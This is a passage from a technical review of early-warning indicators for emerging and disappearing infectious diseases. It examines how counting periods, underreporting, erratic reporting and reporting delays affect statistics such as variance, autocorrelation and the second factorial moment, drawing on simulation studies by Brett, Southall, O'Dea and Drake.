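| 90 days | 6.4 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 24 | 2.2 |
| 365 days | 26 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 6 | 0.9 |

Over the same six years, 30-day counts give the clearest signal of these four, despite having fewer than a quarter as many data points as weekly counts. This agrees with Brett and colleagues' judgement that the gain from longer periods outweighs the loss of data points. When they repeated their simulations with windows of about six years for both weekly and monthly data, their findings were qualitatively the same.

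The advantage of 30-day counts over weekly counts depends on poor reporting and a long infectious period. With full reporting, the weekly autocorrelation is about 12 standard errors from zero and the 30-day autocorrelation about 7. If people are infectious for only a week and 5% of cases are reported, the autocorrelation is 0.28 for weekly counts and 0.48 for 30-day counts, which are about 5 and 4 standard errors from zero.

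It is therefore better for an agency to publish counts for short periods, since an analyst can add weekly counts together but cannot split a monthly one. The period also has to stay the same throughout the analysis. If an agency switched from 30-day to weekly counts in the example, the autocorrelation would drop from 0.28 to 0.09, as if the disease had moved away from the threshold. The variance also depends on the period, and even its trend changed when Brett and colleagues regrouped measles reports from California.

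The decay time calculated from the lag-1 autocorrelation alone also changes with the counting period. At 5% reporting, it is 3 days for weekly counts and 24 days for 30-day counts, but the true value is 300 days.

### When the variance falls

Besides being aggregated, case reports differ from snapshots because they count events instead of people. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020), in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, showed that this difference can reverse the direction of a warning signal.

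They treated new cases as a Poisson count. If new infections occur at a rate of Λ per day (the incidence rate), the number in a short period T has a mean of about ΛT. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the variance of new cases should rise when cases become more common and fall when they become rarer. The coefficient of variation and the skewness should do the opposite.

To test this, they simulated three versions of the SIS model, in which people become susceptible again as soon as they recover. Each version had a population of 10,000 and an infectious period of about five days, and they ran it 500 times, for 500 days each time. In the first version, social distancing lowered R0 from 5 to 0. In the second, vaccination did the same. In the third, rising transmission raised R0 from about 0.6 to 1.2 while infections kept arriving from outside.

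The variance of the number infected rose before emergence and before both kinds of elimination, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. The variance of daily new cases also rose before emergence, but it fell before both kinds of elimination. For elimination by social distancing, Southall and colleagues found an AUC near 1 using the variance of the number infected and near 0 using the variance of new cases. An analyst who applied the theory for the number infected to case reports would therefore expect the variance to rise before elimination, and would draw the wrong conclusion when it fell.

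Other indicators were less dependable. The coefficient of variation rose before elimination in every kind of data, but fell before emergence. Lag-1 autocorrelation rose clearly only in snapshots before elimination, and skewness performed poorly almost everywhere. The emergence results may also somewhat overstate how well the indicators work. Southall and colleagues measured trends over two periods, the shorter of which ended on day 390, ten days before R0 reached 1 in the elimination runs. By their stated parameters, R0 passed 1 around day 333 in the emergence runs, so if the same end date applied there, the trends include almost two months after the threshold.

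### How far the Poisson approximation holds

Southall and colleagues also concluded that the variance in new cases may rise before emergence simply because the mean is rising, and not because of slowing down. The birth-death-immigration process provides a way to test this, because new infections cluster in time exactly as removals do.

For a disease with a one-week infectious period, R0 = 0.9 and full reporting, the variance is 2.3 times the mean in daily counts, 9.7 times in weekly counts and 35 times in 30-day counts. For Poisson counts, the ratio would be 1 in each case. About 90% of the variance of the weekly counts comes from clusters of transmission, and slowing down makes these clusters larger. With 5% reporting, the ratios are only 1.06, 1.4 and 2.7. The conclusion is nearly correct for a poorly reported disease counted over short periods, but far from correct for a well-reported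 disease counted by the month.

The approximation fails because Λ is itself random. If more people than average happen to be infected, new infections occur faster, which keeps the count high for the rest of the period. Southall and colleagues calculated Λ from the average course of the epidemic, which leaves out these fluctuations. They found that, with their parameters, the approximation worked well for periods of up to three days.

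Elimination is a harder case, because there the mean and the clustering move in opposite directions. In the SIS model at a constant R0 above 1, the variance of a count is approximately

ΛT + T² · κ(κV + Λ) · A.

V is the variance of the number infected, κ is how much Λ rises when one more person is infected, and A is defined as before. The first term is the Poisson variance and the second is the effect of clustering. The 2021 review by Southall and colleagues gives a steady-state result equivalent to V = N/R0 for a population of N. The table applies the formula to the social-distancing model, assuming that R0 falls slowly enough for the epidemic to settle at each value.

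| R0 | Number infected | Variance of number infected | Daily new cases: mean | Daily new cases: variance | Weekly new cases: mean | Weekly new cases: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,410 | 11,200 | 7,750 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 1.25 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 400 | 640 | 2,800 | 13,300 |

The variance of daily counts keeps falling as R0 drops, which agrees with what Southall and colleagues found. The variance of weekly counts falls at first but then nearly doubles as R0 drops from 2 to 1.25. Near the threshold, deviations last for 20 days, so a whole week's cases are high or low together. At R0 = 5, most people are already infected and each extra infection removes one of the few susceptible people left, which makes the counts less variable than a Poisson count. The simulated counts before elimination were indeed slightly less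 variable than the Poisson theory predicted.

When only 5% of cases are reported, the weekly variance again falls, from about 550 to 350 and then to 170. A programme therefore needs to know its counting period and reporting probability before it can tell whether a rise or a fall in variance would be a sign of approaching elimination.

### Estimating the rate of incidence

Southall and colleagues proposed avoiding the reversal by tracking the variance of the rate Λ itself. This rate depends directly on the number of people infected, so it slows down at the same threshold. In their simulations, they could calculate the rate exactly from the numbers of infected and susceptible people. A health agency cannot do this, so they also estimated the rate as a moving average of daily new cases over 30 days, a length they call the bandwidth.

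Before emergence, the variance of this estimate rose and stayed close to that of the true rate. Before elimination, it rose to a peak near the threshold but was far from the true rate's variance earlier. Trying bandwidths from 10 to 125 days did not solve this. Southall and colleagues suggest that R0 was changing too quickly for a moving average to follow, and the estimate matched the theory in a simulation where R0 changed more slowly.

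The length of the average alone may explain the error. A 30-day moving average is a 30-day total divided by 30, so it smooths out anything that lasts much less than a month. At a constant R0 of 5, deviations in the social-distancing model fade in little more than a day. The true rate then has a variance of 720, but the formula above gives only about 34 for its 30-day average. At R0 = 1.25, where deviations last 20 days, the values are 180 and 168. The slower simulation started at R0 = 1.2, where deviations also last a long time, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

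Averaging over a month therefore helps, because it suppresses the Poisson noise in the daily counts and leaves, near the threshold, the slow variation that the theory describes. But averaging also creates slow variation of its own. Thirty-day moving averages have a day-to-day correlation of 29/30, or 0.97, even when the daily counts are unrelated to one another, so their autocorrelation is almost useless as a warning.

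The method has other limits. Southall and colleagues assumed perfect reporting. They drew their variance curves by comparing 500 simulated histories of the same epidemic, but an agency has only one history to work with. To calculate the AUC, they used single histories with a window of 50 time steps. On daily data, a window that short cannot hold two 30-day averages that don't overlap. In the vaccination model, the variance of the true rate rose only slightly before the threshold, and its Kendall's tau was −1, which indicates a steady fall. The moving average still showed a rise like the one under social distancing, so part of that rise may come from the smoothing.

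### Filling in the missing days

Researchers who lack daily data have found ways to estimate the reproduction number from weekly totals. A common method compares new cases with earlier ones, using the serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in someone they infect. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* (Ogi-Gittins, Steyn and colleagues, 2025) explains that applying this method directly to weekly totals assumes that no case was infected by another case from the same week. That is clearly wrong for influenza, which has a serial interval of two to four days.

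Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, reconstruct daily counts from weekly totals. Their program first spreads each week's cases evenly over seven days and estimates a reproduction number for the week. It then converts this number into a growth rate, adjusts the daily counts to follow that rate while keeping the weekly total, and repeats the process until the counts stop changing.

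They tested the method on five weeks of influenza-like illness in the US military, for which daily counts also existed. Reproduction numbers estimated from the rebuilt and original counts agreed closely over seven-day windows (R² = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly for single days (R² = 0.13), mainly because the original counts jumped on Mondays. In simulations with strong weekend effects, the rebuilt counts gave more accurate estimates than the original counts.

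Later work also finds that using weekly totals changes estimates little. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) fits a daily model of transmission to weekly hospital admissions. On simulated influenza data, the results were almost the same as with daily admissions, although the estimates may need more smoothing because there are only a seventh as many data points. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) compares a model of weekly totals with a model of daily counts that corrects for the day of the week. The two gave similar estimates, though the daily model's were slightly less uncertain in some periods.

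This success does not carry over to the warning indicators. A reproduction number depends on how fast cases grow from one generation to the next, which weekly totals largely preserve, and the serial interval supplies the missing detail. The indicators depend on fluctuations, and no method can recover fluctuations within a week from the weekly total. The reconstructed daily counts follow a smooth curve, so their autocorrelation reflects the program that produced them more than the disease. Simpler methods have the same problem. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* describes spreading weekly counts evenly over the days and then smoothing them with a 14-day average. That is reasonable for estimating a reproduction number, but an analyst looking for slowing down should use the original totals.

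Rebuilt counts can also distort the timing of a warning. Nash and colleagues found that when transmission changes in the middle of a counting period, the estimated change appears more gradual and seems to start on the period's first day. With two-week totals, the change could appear a week too early. Anyone who used these estimates to date when R0 passed 1 would then misjudge how early an indicator had given its warning.

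Ogi-Gittins and colleagues extended their method to account for underreporting. They simulated daily cases, discarded simulations with too few cases to explain the reports, and weighted the rest by how well they fit a known reporting probability. Simply scaling up the weekly counts gave estimates that looked too precise.

Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) show in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* that the Poisson assumption has a similar effect. In one of their simulations with highly variable counts, intervals meant to contain the true reproduction number 90% of the time did so only about half the time. They then estimated the reproduction number from weekly Ebola cases in Guinea, using four-week windows. The Poisson intervals rarely included 1, so the outbreak nearly always seemed to be clearly growing or clearly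 shrinking. Intervals that allowed for the extra variation often included 1. Němcová and colleagues attribute this variation to causes such as superspreading and incomplete reporting. Long counting periods can add to it, because some people counted in a total will have infected others in the same total.

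## Simulated outbreaks with low and erratic reporting

The formulas so far give the long-run average of each indicator, but a health agency has only one series of reports. In 2018, Brett and colleagues tested whether the trends still show up in a single series when reporting is poor. They simulated emerging and stable diseases, degraded the case counts in controlled ways, and measured how well each of the ten indicators distinguished the emerging diseases from the stable ones.

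### The experiment

The simulated population averaged one million people, with births, deaths and a life expectancy of 70 years. People who recovered stayed immune, and about one person a week caught the disease from outside the population. In the emerging outbreaks, R0 rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 years, as might happen if a pathogen slowly evolved to escape vaccine immunity or an animal virus slowly adapted to people. In the stable outbreaks, R0 stayed at 0, so all cases came from outside.

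Brett and colleagues simulated average infectious periods of 7 or 30 days, with weekly or monthly case counts. They tested 21 reporting probabilities from 1 down to 1/256, each about three quarters of the one before, and set the reporting dispersion, φ, to 100, 1 or 0.01. They ran each scenario 1,000 times for each of the 252 combinations, producing about half a million series of reports.

The reporting errors followed the negative binomial rule, in which a small φ makes the reported share vary widely. The next table shows the effect of each value of φ on a week with ten true cases and a reporting probability of 10%. The average number of reports is 1 in every row.

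| φ | Chance of no reports | Variance | Average number of reports, when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.955 | 101 | 22 |

At φ = 0.01, the agency reports no cases in about 21 weeks out of 22. In the remaining week it reports 22 cases on average, more than twice the true number. Brett and colleagues meant this as a harsh test and thought that real reports of an emerging disease were unlikely to be so erratic. Looker and colleagues later applied the same rule to a COVID-like epidemic in a simulated population of 100,000. They ruled out even φ = 0.1, because the cases reported at the peak then outnumbered the inhabitants. Their argument only works for large epidemics, because a report of 22 cases when ten people are ill is wrong but still far below the population size.

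### Mean and variance

With perfect snapshots, seven of the ten indicators separated emerging from stable outbreaks almost without error. The exceptions were the coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis.

The mean, the variance and the first differenced variance did almost as well with imperfect reports. Their AUC was close to 1 when φ was 1 or 100, largely regardless of the reporting probability, the infectious period and the counting period. Pooling 69 counts in each window helps explain this. If an agency records 5% of cases, a 69-week window contains about three reported cases at R0 = 0 and 33 at R0 = 0.9. Even at a reporting probability of 1/256, the stable disease produces about four reported cases in 20 years and the emerging one about four times as many, with over 40% of them in the last two years.

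The variance performs well at low reporting mainly because the mean does. With 5% reporting, φ = 100 and R0 = 0.9, the variance of weekly reports is only about 1.5 times their mean, so roughly two thirds of it would remain even if the cases were unrelated. A high AUC for the variance in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that anyone could detect slowing down from such data.

At φ = 0.01, the counting period began to matter. With weekly counts, the mean and the variance still had an AUC above 0.85, and the first differenced variance had an AUC of about 0.66. With monthly counts, all three performed poorly, probably because so few of the counts were above zero. Under the negative binomial rule, a stable disease with ρ = 1 produces about 32 nonzero weekly counts in 20 years, but only about 14 nonzero monthly counts.

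Part of this disadvantage arises because Brett and colleagues applied the reporting error once per counting period, so each monthly count had a single random multiplier. An agency that added up four equally busy weeks of erratic reports would have four separate multipliers, which partly cancel out. The total would follow the same rule with φ four times as large. In the example above, about 30 months would have reports instead of 14. The poor monthly results therefore apply to an agency whose reporting succeeds or fails a month at a time, and don't show that an analyst should avoid adding up weekly reports.

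### Correlation between reports

Low reporting more strongly impairs the autocorrelation, autocovariance and decay time, which all depend on how neighbouring reports vary together. With steady reporting (φ = 100) and more than a third of cases reported, their AUC stayed above 0.77 for every infectious period and counting period. For weekly counts of a disease with a one-week infectious period, their AUC fell from 1.000 with full reporting to 0.831 with 5% reporting.

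The next table helps explain this. It gives theoretical values, calculated from O'Dea and Drake's equations, for weekly counts with 5% reporting (ρ = 0.047) and a one-week infectious period. Each entry shows how a value changes as R0 rises from 0 to 0.9, which takes 18 of the 20 years.

| φ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Index of dispersion | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 → 0.26 | 1.05 → 1.47 | 4.7 → 1.8 |
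| 1 | 0 → 0.16 | 1.14 → 2.39 | 4.9 → 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0 → 0.004 | 10.5 → 95 | 14.9 → 14.1 |

Halfway through the 20 years, when R0 is 0.5, the autocorrelation at φ = 100 has risen only to 0.03. Estimates from a window of 69 unrelated reports have a standard error of about 0.12, so they vary mostly by chance for at least the first ten years. With full reporting, the autocorrelation would be 0.21 at the halfway point and 0.75 after 18 years, which is much easier to detect.

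The decay time offers no more protection against underreporting here than the lag-1 autocorrelation, because Brett and colleagues computed it from that autocorrelation alone instead of fitting it across several lags. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the values, which is the same for both indicators as long as the autocorrelation stays positive, so they have the same tau.

The autocorrelation, autocovariance and decay time did worst when people were infectious for a month and the counts were weekly, as the earlier calculations for long infectious periods suggest. In that case, they became unreliable once reporting fell below about 6%. When φ was 0.01, they failed in every combination, as the last row of the table suggests.

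The variance also outperformed the autocorrelation in simulations by Olajide and colleagues, in which 80% of newly infected people reported their illness. When random disturbances grew in proportion to the number of people in each group, the variance among reporting patients had an AUC close to 1. When the disturbances had a fixed size, its AUC was about 0.71 at the lowest noise level, compared with 0.57 for the autocorrelation. The AUC of the variance fell as the noise increased. These disturbances affected the spread of the disease, not the reporting, and the model tracked the number of reporting patients exactly. The results are therefore better evidence for ranking the variance above the autocorrelation than for any claim about erratic reporting.

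### Why some erratic reporting helps the index of dispersion

The index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean, did best at the intermediate value, φ = 1. The advantage was greatest when few cases were reported.

Brett and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. If one ignores chance variation in the true number of cases, the index for the reports is

1 + ρνT/(φ(1−R0)),

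where νT is the number of imports per counting period. A smaller φ makes the second term larger, so the index responds more strongly as R0 rises. In the table, the increase is 0.42 at φ = 100 and 1.25 at φ = 1. But a smaller φ also makes the reports more volatile, so the estimate from any one window becomes less trustworthy. At φ = 0.01 the index should in theory rise from 10.5 to 95, but most of that rise comes from a few enormous reports, which many windows don't contain.

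In the simulations with φ = 100, the AUC dropped sharply when reporting fell to around 5% with weekly counts, and to around 3% with monthly counts and a 30-day infectious period. Low reporting affected the index least with monthly counts and a one-week infectious period. At φ = 0.01, the index performed best with weekly counts and a one-week infectious period, with an AUC of about 0.71 at 5% reporting.

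The index rises faster at φ = 1 because the reporting error grows with the number of cases. Much of what the index measures is therefore error, so this result is not a reason for agencies to welcome erratic reporting.

### Indicators that improve as cases go missing

Brett and colleagues found that, with weekly counts and steady reporting, the coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis became better indicators of emergence as more cases went unreported.

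In the simple model, the coefficient of variation of a snapshot does not change with R0. In the simulations with weekly snapshots and a one-week infectious period, it had an AUC of 0.18, so it tended to fall before emergence, probably because a 69-week window covers only a few decay times near the threshold and misses some of the slow variation. With fully reported weekly cases instead of snapshots, the AUC was 0.005. At 5% reporting, it was 0.000 to three decimal places, where 0 means perfect separation, and the skewness and kurtosis had AUCs of 0.003 and 0.009. All three statistics fell as R0 rose, although in theory the skewness and kurtosis of snapshots should rise.

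O’Dea and Drake's equations make Brett and colleagues' rough explanation of this more exact for the coefficient of variation. With steady reporting, its square is approximately

1/m + (squared coefficient of variation of the true cases),

where m is the average number of reports. For weekly cases in this example, the second term hardly moves: it is 1 at R0 = 0 and 0.97 at R0 = 0.9. Almost all of the trend therefore comes from 1/m. With full reporting, 1/m falls from 1 to 0.1. At 5% reporting it falls from 21 to 2.1, which swamps the second term.

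The indicator therefore improves because it has become an indirect measure of the mean number of reports. It falls when reports become more common for any reason, so a rise in imported cases would lower it even if chance clusters were not taking longer to die out.

The direction of the trend also depends on details that an agency may not know. According to the same equations, as R0 increases from 0 to 0.9, the coefficient of variation of 30-day counts rises from 0.69 to 0.92 if every case is reported but falls from 2.3 to 1.1 if 5% are. In the simulations with monthly counts, high reporting and φ = 100, all three indicators carried little information. At φ = 0.01, they performed poorly under every combination. The coefficient of variation did so because it barely changes, as the table shows.

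Brett and colleagues therefore call the three indicators unreliable despite their near-perfect scores. An agency could use them if it knew that its reporting was low and steady, but the researchers doubt that anyone would know this about an emerging disease.

Early-warning indicators can be unreliable even when every case is reported. In *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020) simulated a measles-like disease in five models of increasing complexity, assuming complete reporting. The three indicators still moved in different directions in different models. Because of that assumption, the results don't show how underreporting affects the indicators. The team took their candidate indicators, their use of the AUC as a score and the grouping of weekly counts into four-week totals from the 2018 work on imperfect data.

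Indicators that perform poorly alone can be useful in combination. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, trained a statistical classifier on 10,000 simulated series, each with its own reporting probability, importation rate and population size, and with negative binomial reporting errors. The classifier calculated a weighted sum of eight indicators. It gave the most weight to skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, and these three together performed nearly as well as all eight. Used individually, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation performed worst of the eight.

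The weights for the kurtosis and the coefficient of variation were negative, so the classifier was responding to differences between the indicators. The simple model suggests why this might work. For perfect snapshots, the skewness divided by the coefficient of variation equals 1 + R0. If each infected person is detected with probability ρ, the ratio becomes

1 + ρR0/(1 − R0 + ρR0).

At 5% detection, the ratio of the skewness to the coefficient of variation is 1.05 at R0 = 0.5 and 1.31 at R0 = 0.9. It rises from 1 to 2 as R0 goes from 0 to 1 at any detection probability ρ, even though low reporting can reverse the trend in the skewness itself. The ratio does not depend on the importation rate. The classifier used a weighted sum, not a ratio, but it could exploit the same relationship.

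### Whether imperfect data are a barrier

Brett and colleagues found in 2018 that seven of ten warning indicators performed well in most realistic reporting scenarios. They concluded that imperfect data are "not a barrier" to using the indicators for many potentially emerging diseases, as long as there are enough imported cases for an agency to detect one occasionally before the disease emerges. They excluded Ebola because estimates of its R0 have consistently been above 1, and HIV because its infections last so long.

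The simulations support the claim for an agency that misses a constant share of cases. In each run ρ stayed the same for 20 years, so the results do not apply where the reporting rate drifts. Reporting can also stop. The CDC dropped mumps from its weekly report in 2002 after a period of few cases, and large outbreaks followed, notably in 2006. The simulated errors were also independent from one period to the next, whereas a staff shortage can cause errors that persist for months. The negative binomial rule can overstate the number of cases, but it never produces reports in a week without any. In practice, other diseases can be mistaken for the one being tracked and reported in such weeks. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) addresses this problem.

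Keeping the importation rate fixed favoured the mean and the variance. Doubling the number of imports raises the mean exactly as much as increasing R0 from 0 to 0.5, so both indicators would give false alarms if travel also changed. Brett and colleagues acknowledge that these two indicators are the most robust to imperfect data but not necessarily the best, and that the index of dispersion, the autocorrelation and the decay time might perform better when importation is uncertain. That would be a problem for an agency with poor reporting, because the performance of these alternatives falls more when cases are missed.

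The stable disease used for comparison was also easy to recognise because it had no transmission at all, although the patterns were similar when both scenarios started at R0 = 0.5. In one of these repeats, Brett and colleagues shortened the approach to R0 = 1 from 20 years to 10. R0 still increased by 0.05 a year, as in the main experiment, because it rose only from 0.5 to 1. The repeats therefore provide little evidence that the results hold for diseases that emerge faster.

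The AUC measures how well an analyst can recognise an emerging disease when it reaches the threshold, with no time left to prepare, because the trend covers all 20 years and R0 reaches 1 only at the end. The centred windows also delay detection. Each includes 34 later reports, which cover eight months of weekly counts or almost three years of monthly ones. Brett and colleagues shortened the windows near the end of the series, so they used no data from after the threshold, but a monthly value dated to year 18 still uses data up to year 20. An agency that wanted two years' notice would have to work without data from the last two years, when the autocorrelation rises fastest.

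In their COVID-like simulations, Looker and colleagues used only past data and counted a detection when an indicator exceeded its usual range on three consecutive days. With 80% reporting and φ = 1, detection times were nearly the same as with perfect knowledge of how many people were infected. This was a mild test of reporting, since thousands of people were infected and most cases appeared in the data. To isolate the fluctuations, the team also subtracted the average of all their simulations, which no agency can do. When transmission rose gradually from a low level, most detections came after R0 had passed 1, even with perfect data.

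An indicator with a fairly high AUC can still miss most emerging diseases and raise mostly false alarms. At 5% reporting, the autocorrelation had an AUC of 0.831. If Kendall's tau were normally distributed with the same spread among emerging and stable diseases, an alarm level that only 5% of stable diseases exceed would catch about 39% of emerging ones. If one in 20 monitored diseases were emerging, about seven in ten alarms would be false.

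Brett and Rohani's classifier had a harder task in several ways. Its windows contained only past data, the importation rate differed between series, and R0 in the stable diseases fluctuated around a constant level instead of staying at 0. In cross-validation, its average AUC on series it had not been trained on was 0.68. This average weights every date in a ten-year approach to the threshold equally, including dates long before the threshold, so it is not directly comparable with the 2018 values. Performance was lower when reporting, importation and population size drifted.

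Poor sampling can also reverse a weak signal. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* describes a laboratory experiment on water fleas, as well as 1,000 simulations of a warming population and 1,000 of a population at a constant temperature. With complete daily data from the simulations, the variance had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.63 over the 60 days before the threshold, depending on the window. When the researchers imitated the experiment's sampling by testing 12 of 170 animals every third day, the AUC of the variance fell to 0.463, meaning that the variance was slightly more likely to fall than to rise before emergence. The AUC of the autocorrelation fell to 0.446, while the AUC of the mean fell only slightly, from 0.65–0.67 to 0.622.

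The signals were already weak before the sampling, probably because 60 days and 170 animals provide far less data than 20 years and a million people. In the first 60 days of the laboratory experiment, no sample from the control populations contained more than two infected animals, and none from the warmed populations contained more than five. The series had so many zeros that the researchers could not calculate trends for the skewness, the kurtosis, the autocorrelation or the decay time. An agency can have the same problem at the bottom of the range that Brett and colleagues tested, where R0 = 0, the reporting probability is 1/256, and about three quarters of 69-week windows contain no reports.

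## Telling a rise in reporting from a rise in transmission

A weekly case count can grow fivefold because five times as many people are infected, or because health workers notice five times the share of infections. A new laboratory test or a news story about one outbreak can raise the probability that an infection is reported, even if the disease spreads no faster. In the 2018 simulations by Brett and colleagues, that probability stayed constant during each run, so their results don't show how to tell a rise in reporting from a rise in transmission. O'Dea and Drake designed simulations to do so.

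### Four scenarios

They simulated 520 weeks of reports, 1,000 times for each of four scenarios. One infection a week arrived from outside, people were infectious for a week on average, and each case had the same chance of entering that week's count. In one scenario, the reporting probability rose from 10% to 50% while R0 stayed at 0.9. In another, R0 rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while reporting stayed at 50%. The other two combined the rise in R0 with a rise or a fall in reporting. The table gives the starting and ending values calculated from their formulas. F is the normalised second factorial moment, which in theory does not depend on the reporting probability.

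| Scenario | Mean weekly reports | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rises | 1 → 5 | 1.9 → 27 | 0.44 → 0.76 | 1.87 → 1.87 |
| Transmission rises | 1 → 5 | 1.4 → 27 | 0.22 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Both rise | 0.2 → 5 | 0.22 → 27 | 0.06 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Transmission rises, reporting falls | 1 → 1 | 1.4 → 1.9 | 0.22 → 0.44 | 1.43 → 1.87 |

The first two scenarios start and end with the same mean. They also end in the same state, with R0 at 0.9 and half the cases reported, so no statistic computed from the last few weeks could distinguish them. An analyst would need data from the early years, when cases were already clustered in one scenario and much less so in the other.

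The mean case count follows a different path in each scenario. Halfway through, it has reached 3 if reporting is improving but only 1.7 if transmission is rising, because rising transmission increases the mean faster and faster as R0 nears 1. The paths differ only because O'Dea and Drake changed both reporting and transmission at a steady rate. Reporting that improved slowly at first and quickly later would produce the same curve as rising transmission.

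When reporting and transmission both rise, the mean grows 25-fold and is a more sensitive indicator than F. O'Dea and Drake think this combination is plausible, since doctors may recognise a disease more readily once it is common. Reporting can also fall as transmission rises. If a health department cuts back contact tracing, it finds fewer cases, and the people it misses go on infecting others. In the fourth scenario, the mean stays at exactly 1 for all ten years because the reporting probability shrinks in proportion to the distance to the threshold. An agency watching only the number of reports would think the disease was stable while R0 climbed to 0.9. The variance and autocorrelation rise in this case, but they also rise when only reporting improves.

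### Why one series is not enough

F behaves as the theory predicts only on average. O'Dea and Drake estimated it in a moving window of the latest 52 weeks, and in single series the scatter of the estimates was about five times the change they were trying to detect. They concluded that this method cannot reliably reveal a rise in transmission from one series. At R0 = 0.9, a year of data covers only about five decay times, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a large cluster occurred that year.

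To solve this, O'Dea and Drake computed F separately for each of 1,000 series and averaged the results. The average was steady enough for an alarm level of 1.5 to separate low transmission, in weeks 1 to 250, from high transmission afterwards. In their plain-language summary, they say the parallel series might be case reports from many cities over the same period.

Averaging independent series divides the scatter by the square root of the number of series. Averaging 25 series would reduce the scatter to the size of the change, 100 to half that size, and 1,000 to about a sixth. The method therefore needs many cases. In the simulations, 1,000 places together produced 1,000 reports a week at the start and 5,000 a week at the end. The final weekly total is nearly as large as the number of measles cases the United States recorded in 2026 up to mid-November.

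Real cities are not independent either, because they share school holidays, travel seasons and national health policies. If the estimates from any two cities had a correlation of 0.05, the average over 1,000 cities would still have a scatter slightly larger than the change in F, and adding more cities would barely reduce it.

Adding more series doesn't remove bias either. By O'Dea and Drake's formula, F passes 1.5 when R0 is about 0.58, which should show up in the 52-week windows by about week 130. Their alarm level worked from around week 250, which suggests that the estimates were too low. The likely reason is that some fluctuations near the threshold last for much of a year and become part of the average in a 52-week window. One could instead pool the data by dividing the average of x(x−1) across all places by the square of the average count, but then differences between places look like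 clustering. Two towns with unrelated cases, averaging one and three reports a week, would have a pooled F of 1.25 instead of 1.

O'Dea and Drake also tested a mix of different places. They drew each place's removal rate and importation rate at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 per week, and varied the starting levels of R0 and reporting slightly. The averages behaved much as before. They acknowledge that this was a limited check. With their stated parameters, about 30% of the places would pass R0 = 1 before the end of the rising-transmission scenario, so the test covers more than the approach to the threshold. Transmission also rose everywhere at once. If it rose in only 100 of the 1,000 places, average F would increase by about 0.04, which is less than the remaining scatter of 0.07.

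A sudden change in reporting can also raise F and cause a false alarm. The reporting probability ρ cancels out only if it is nearly constant within the window. Otherwise, F is multiplied by the average of ρ² divided by the square of the average ρ. A gradual rise in reporting from 10% to 50% over ten years makes little difference to F in any one window. If the same rise happened overnight, F would be multiplied by 1.44 in a window with half its weeks on each side of the change. A disease with R0 = 0.5 would then have an F of about 2.1, higher than the 1.87 it would have at R0 = 0.9 without the change in reporting. An analyst who knows when reporting changed can avoid this by starting a new window on that date.

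### Are the mean and the variance good indicators?

Two papers published within eleven weeks of each other in 2018 reached apparently opposite conclusions about the two simplest indicators, the mean and the variance. Brett and colleagues found that imperfect reporting affects these indicators least. O'Dea and Drake, who also co-wrote Brett's paper, called both poor.

Brett and colleagues asked whether an indicator still rises before emergence when an agency misses a constant share of cases. The mean does, because missing nine cases in ten makes it ten times smaller at every date and leaves its trend intact. O'Dea and Drake instead required a good indicator to respond to the gap between transmission and removal but not to the reporting probability, ρ. The mean fails the second requirement because it is proportional to ρ/(1−R0). Doubling ρ has the same effect on it as raising R0 from 0 to 0.5,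 or from 0.8 to 0.9.

Both conclusions are therefore right, and which one matters depends on the agency. Reporting may be nearly constant for a disease that has been notifiable for decades, with the same case definition and laboratories. This is much less likely for an emerging disease, because doctors are still learning its symptoms and laboratories are still introducing tests.

The mean would probably not have scored so high in the first study if approaching epidemics had been compared with stable diseases whose reporting was improving. Kendall's tau measures only how consistently an indicator rises, so with enough cases a slow improvement in reporting could score as high as an approaching epidemic. According to O'Dea and Drake, many outbreak detection systems already in use have the same problem, because they are likely to raise an alarm whenever the average number of reports increases.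 O'Dea and Drake suggest adding indicators such as F to these systems, though they consider this use highly experimental for now.

### Reporting delays and nowcasting

In every surveillance system that counts cases by the date of symptoms or testing, the reporting probability predictably appears to drop over the most recent weeks, because some cases have not yet been reported. It recovers as late reports come in. The length of the drop depends on the reporting delay. *Nowcast-It* (2025) gives typical delays of days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and even years for AIDS.

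*An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 20% of each week's norovirus cases in England were reported only after the week had ended. Without a correction, the newest counts fell even when cases were not falling. The official reports avoid this by leaving out the latest week, so readers see any real change a week later.

If an agency counts cases by the day they are reported, old cases mix with new ones. *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025) explains that in a shrinking epidemic, a day's reports can then exceed that day's actual cases, which can make the estimated reproduction number too high.

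Delays also affect F, by an amount that depends on the length of the window. Suppose that 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the cases from the last four weeks, from oldest to most recent, have arrived. This raises F by 2% in a 52-week window and by 12% in an eight-week window, from 1.43 to 1.60 at R0 = 0.5. O'Dea and Drake suggest that averaging many series could allow windows short enough for reporting to be nearly constant within them. For delays like these, that would mean a window of a week or two.

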